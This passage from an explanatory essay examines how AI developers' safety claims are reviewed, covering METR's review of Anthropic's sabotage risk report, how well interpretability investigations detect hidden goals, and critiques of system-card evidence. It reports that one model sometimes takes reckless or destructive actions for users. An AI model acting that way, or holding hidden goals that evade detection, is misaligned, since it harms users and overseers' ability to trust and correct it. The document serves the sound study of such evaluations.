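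The clearest examples of invited critique concern developers' claims that their models are safe. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. It later reviewed the section on AI systems that automate research in another Anthropic risk report. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated the revisions it expected Anthropic to make to the report. This second review did not cover evidence from inside the model.

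### Evidence from inside developers' models

Developers now use interpretability evidence in their safety arguments. In the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model had no dangerous, coherent goals of its own. One supporting claim was that simulated scenarios, interpretability investigations, monitoring and external testing had found no evidence of such goals.

How reassuring it is to find no hidden goals depends on how often the investigations would find them if they existed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If an investigation finds 90% of hidden goals and raises no false alarms, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1%. If it finds only 30%, the chance falls to about 7%. The obvious way to estimate detection rates is to test investigations on planted behaviours, but the rates vary a lot with how researchers planted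 the behaviour.

A positive finding needs a false alarm rate. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card (a report that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". But a feature labelled as guilt or wrongdoing might also be active whenever a text mentions breaking rules. To check for this, researchers could run the same analysis on harmless actions described in similar words, and on stories in which someone else breaks the rules.

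*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raised this kind of objection to the earlier system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had studied the model's misaligned behaviour with directions that represent emotions, sparse autoencoder features, and a tool that describes activations in words. Peiris found that the card does not report results from its two main sets of tools together on the episodes that matter most for alignment, and that two different hypotheses fit the published findings. She proposes a test to distinguish them. Applying both sets of tools to the same episodes would presumably have taken Anthropic little extra work, since it already had the tools and the transcripts.

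In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 placed the analyses of model internals under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment", where they take up about four of the card's more than 200 pages. The card's summary bases its alignment conclusions on behavioural audits, monitoring and outside testing, and reports no finding from model internals. This use of the evidence is more modest than June's claim about awareness, and seems better suited to methods whose error rates are uncertain.

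Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in that card itself, and the card includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment. Anthropic does not release these models' weights, so outsiders can't repeat an analysis of the activations unless it gives them access. Peiris had only the published card to work from.
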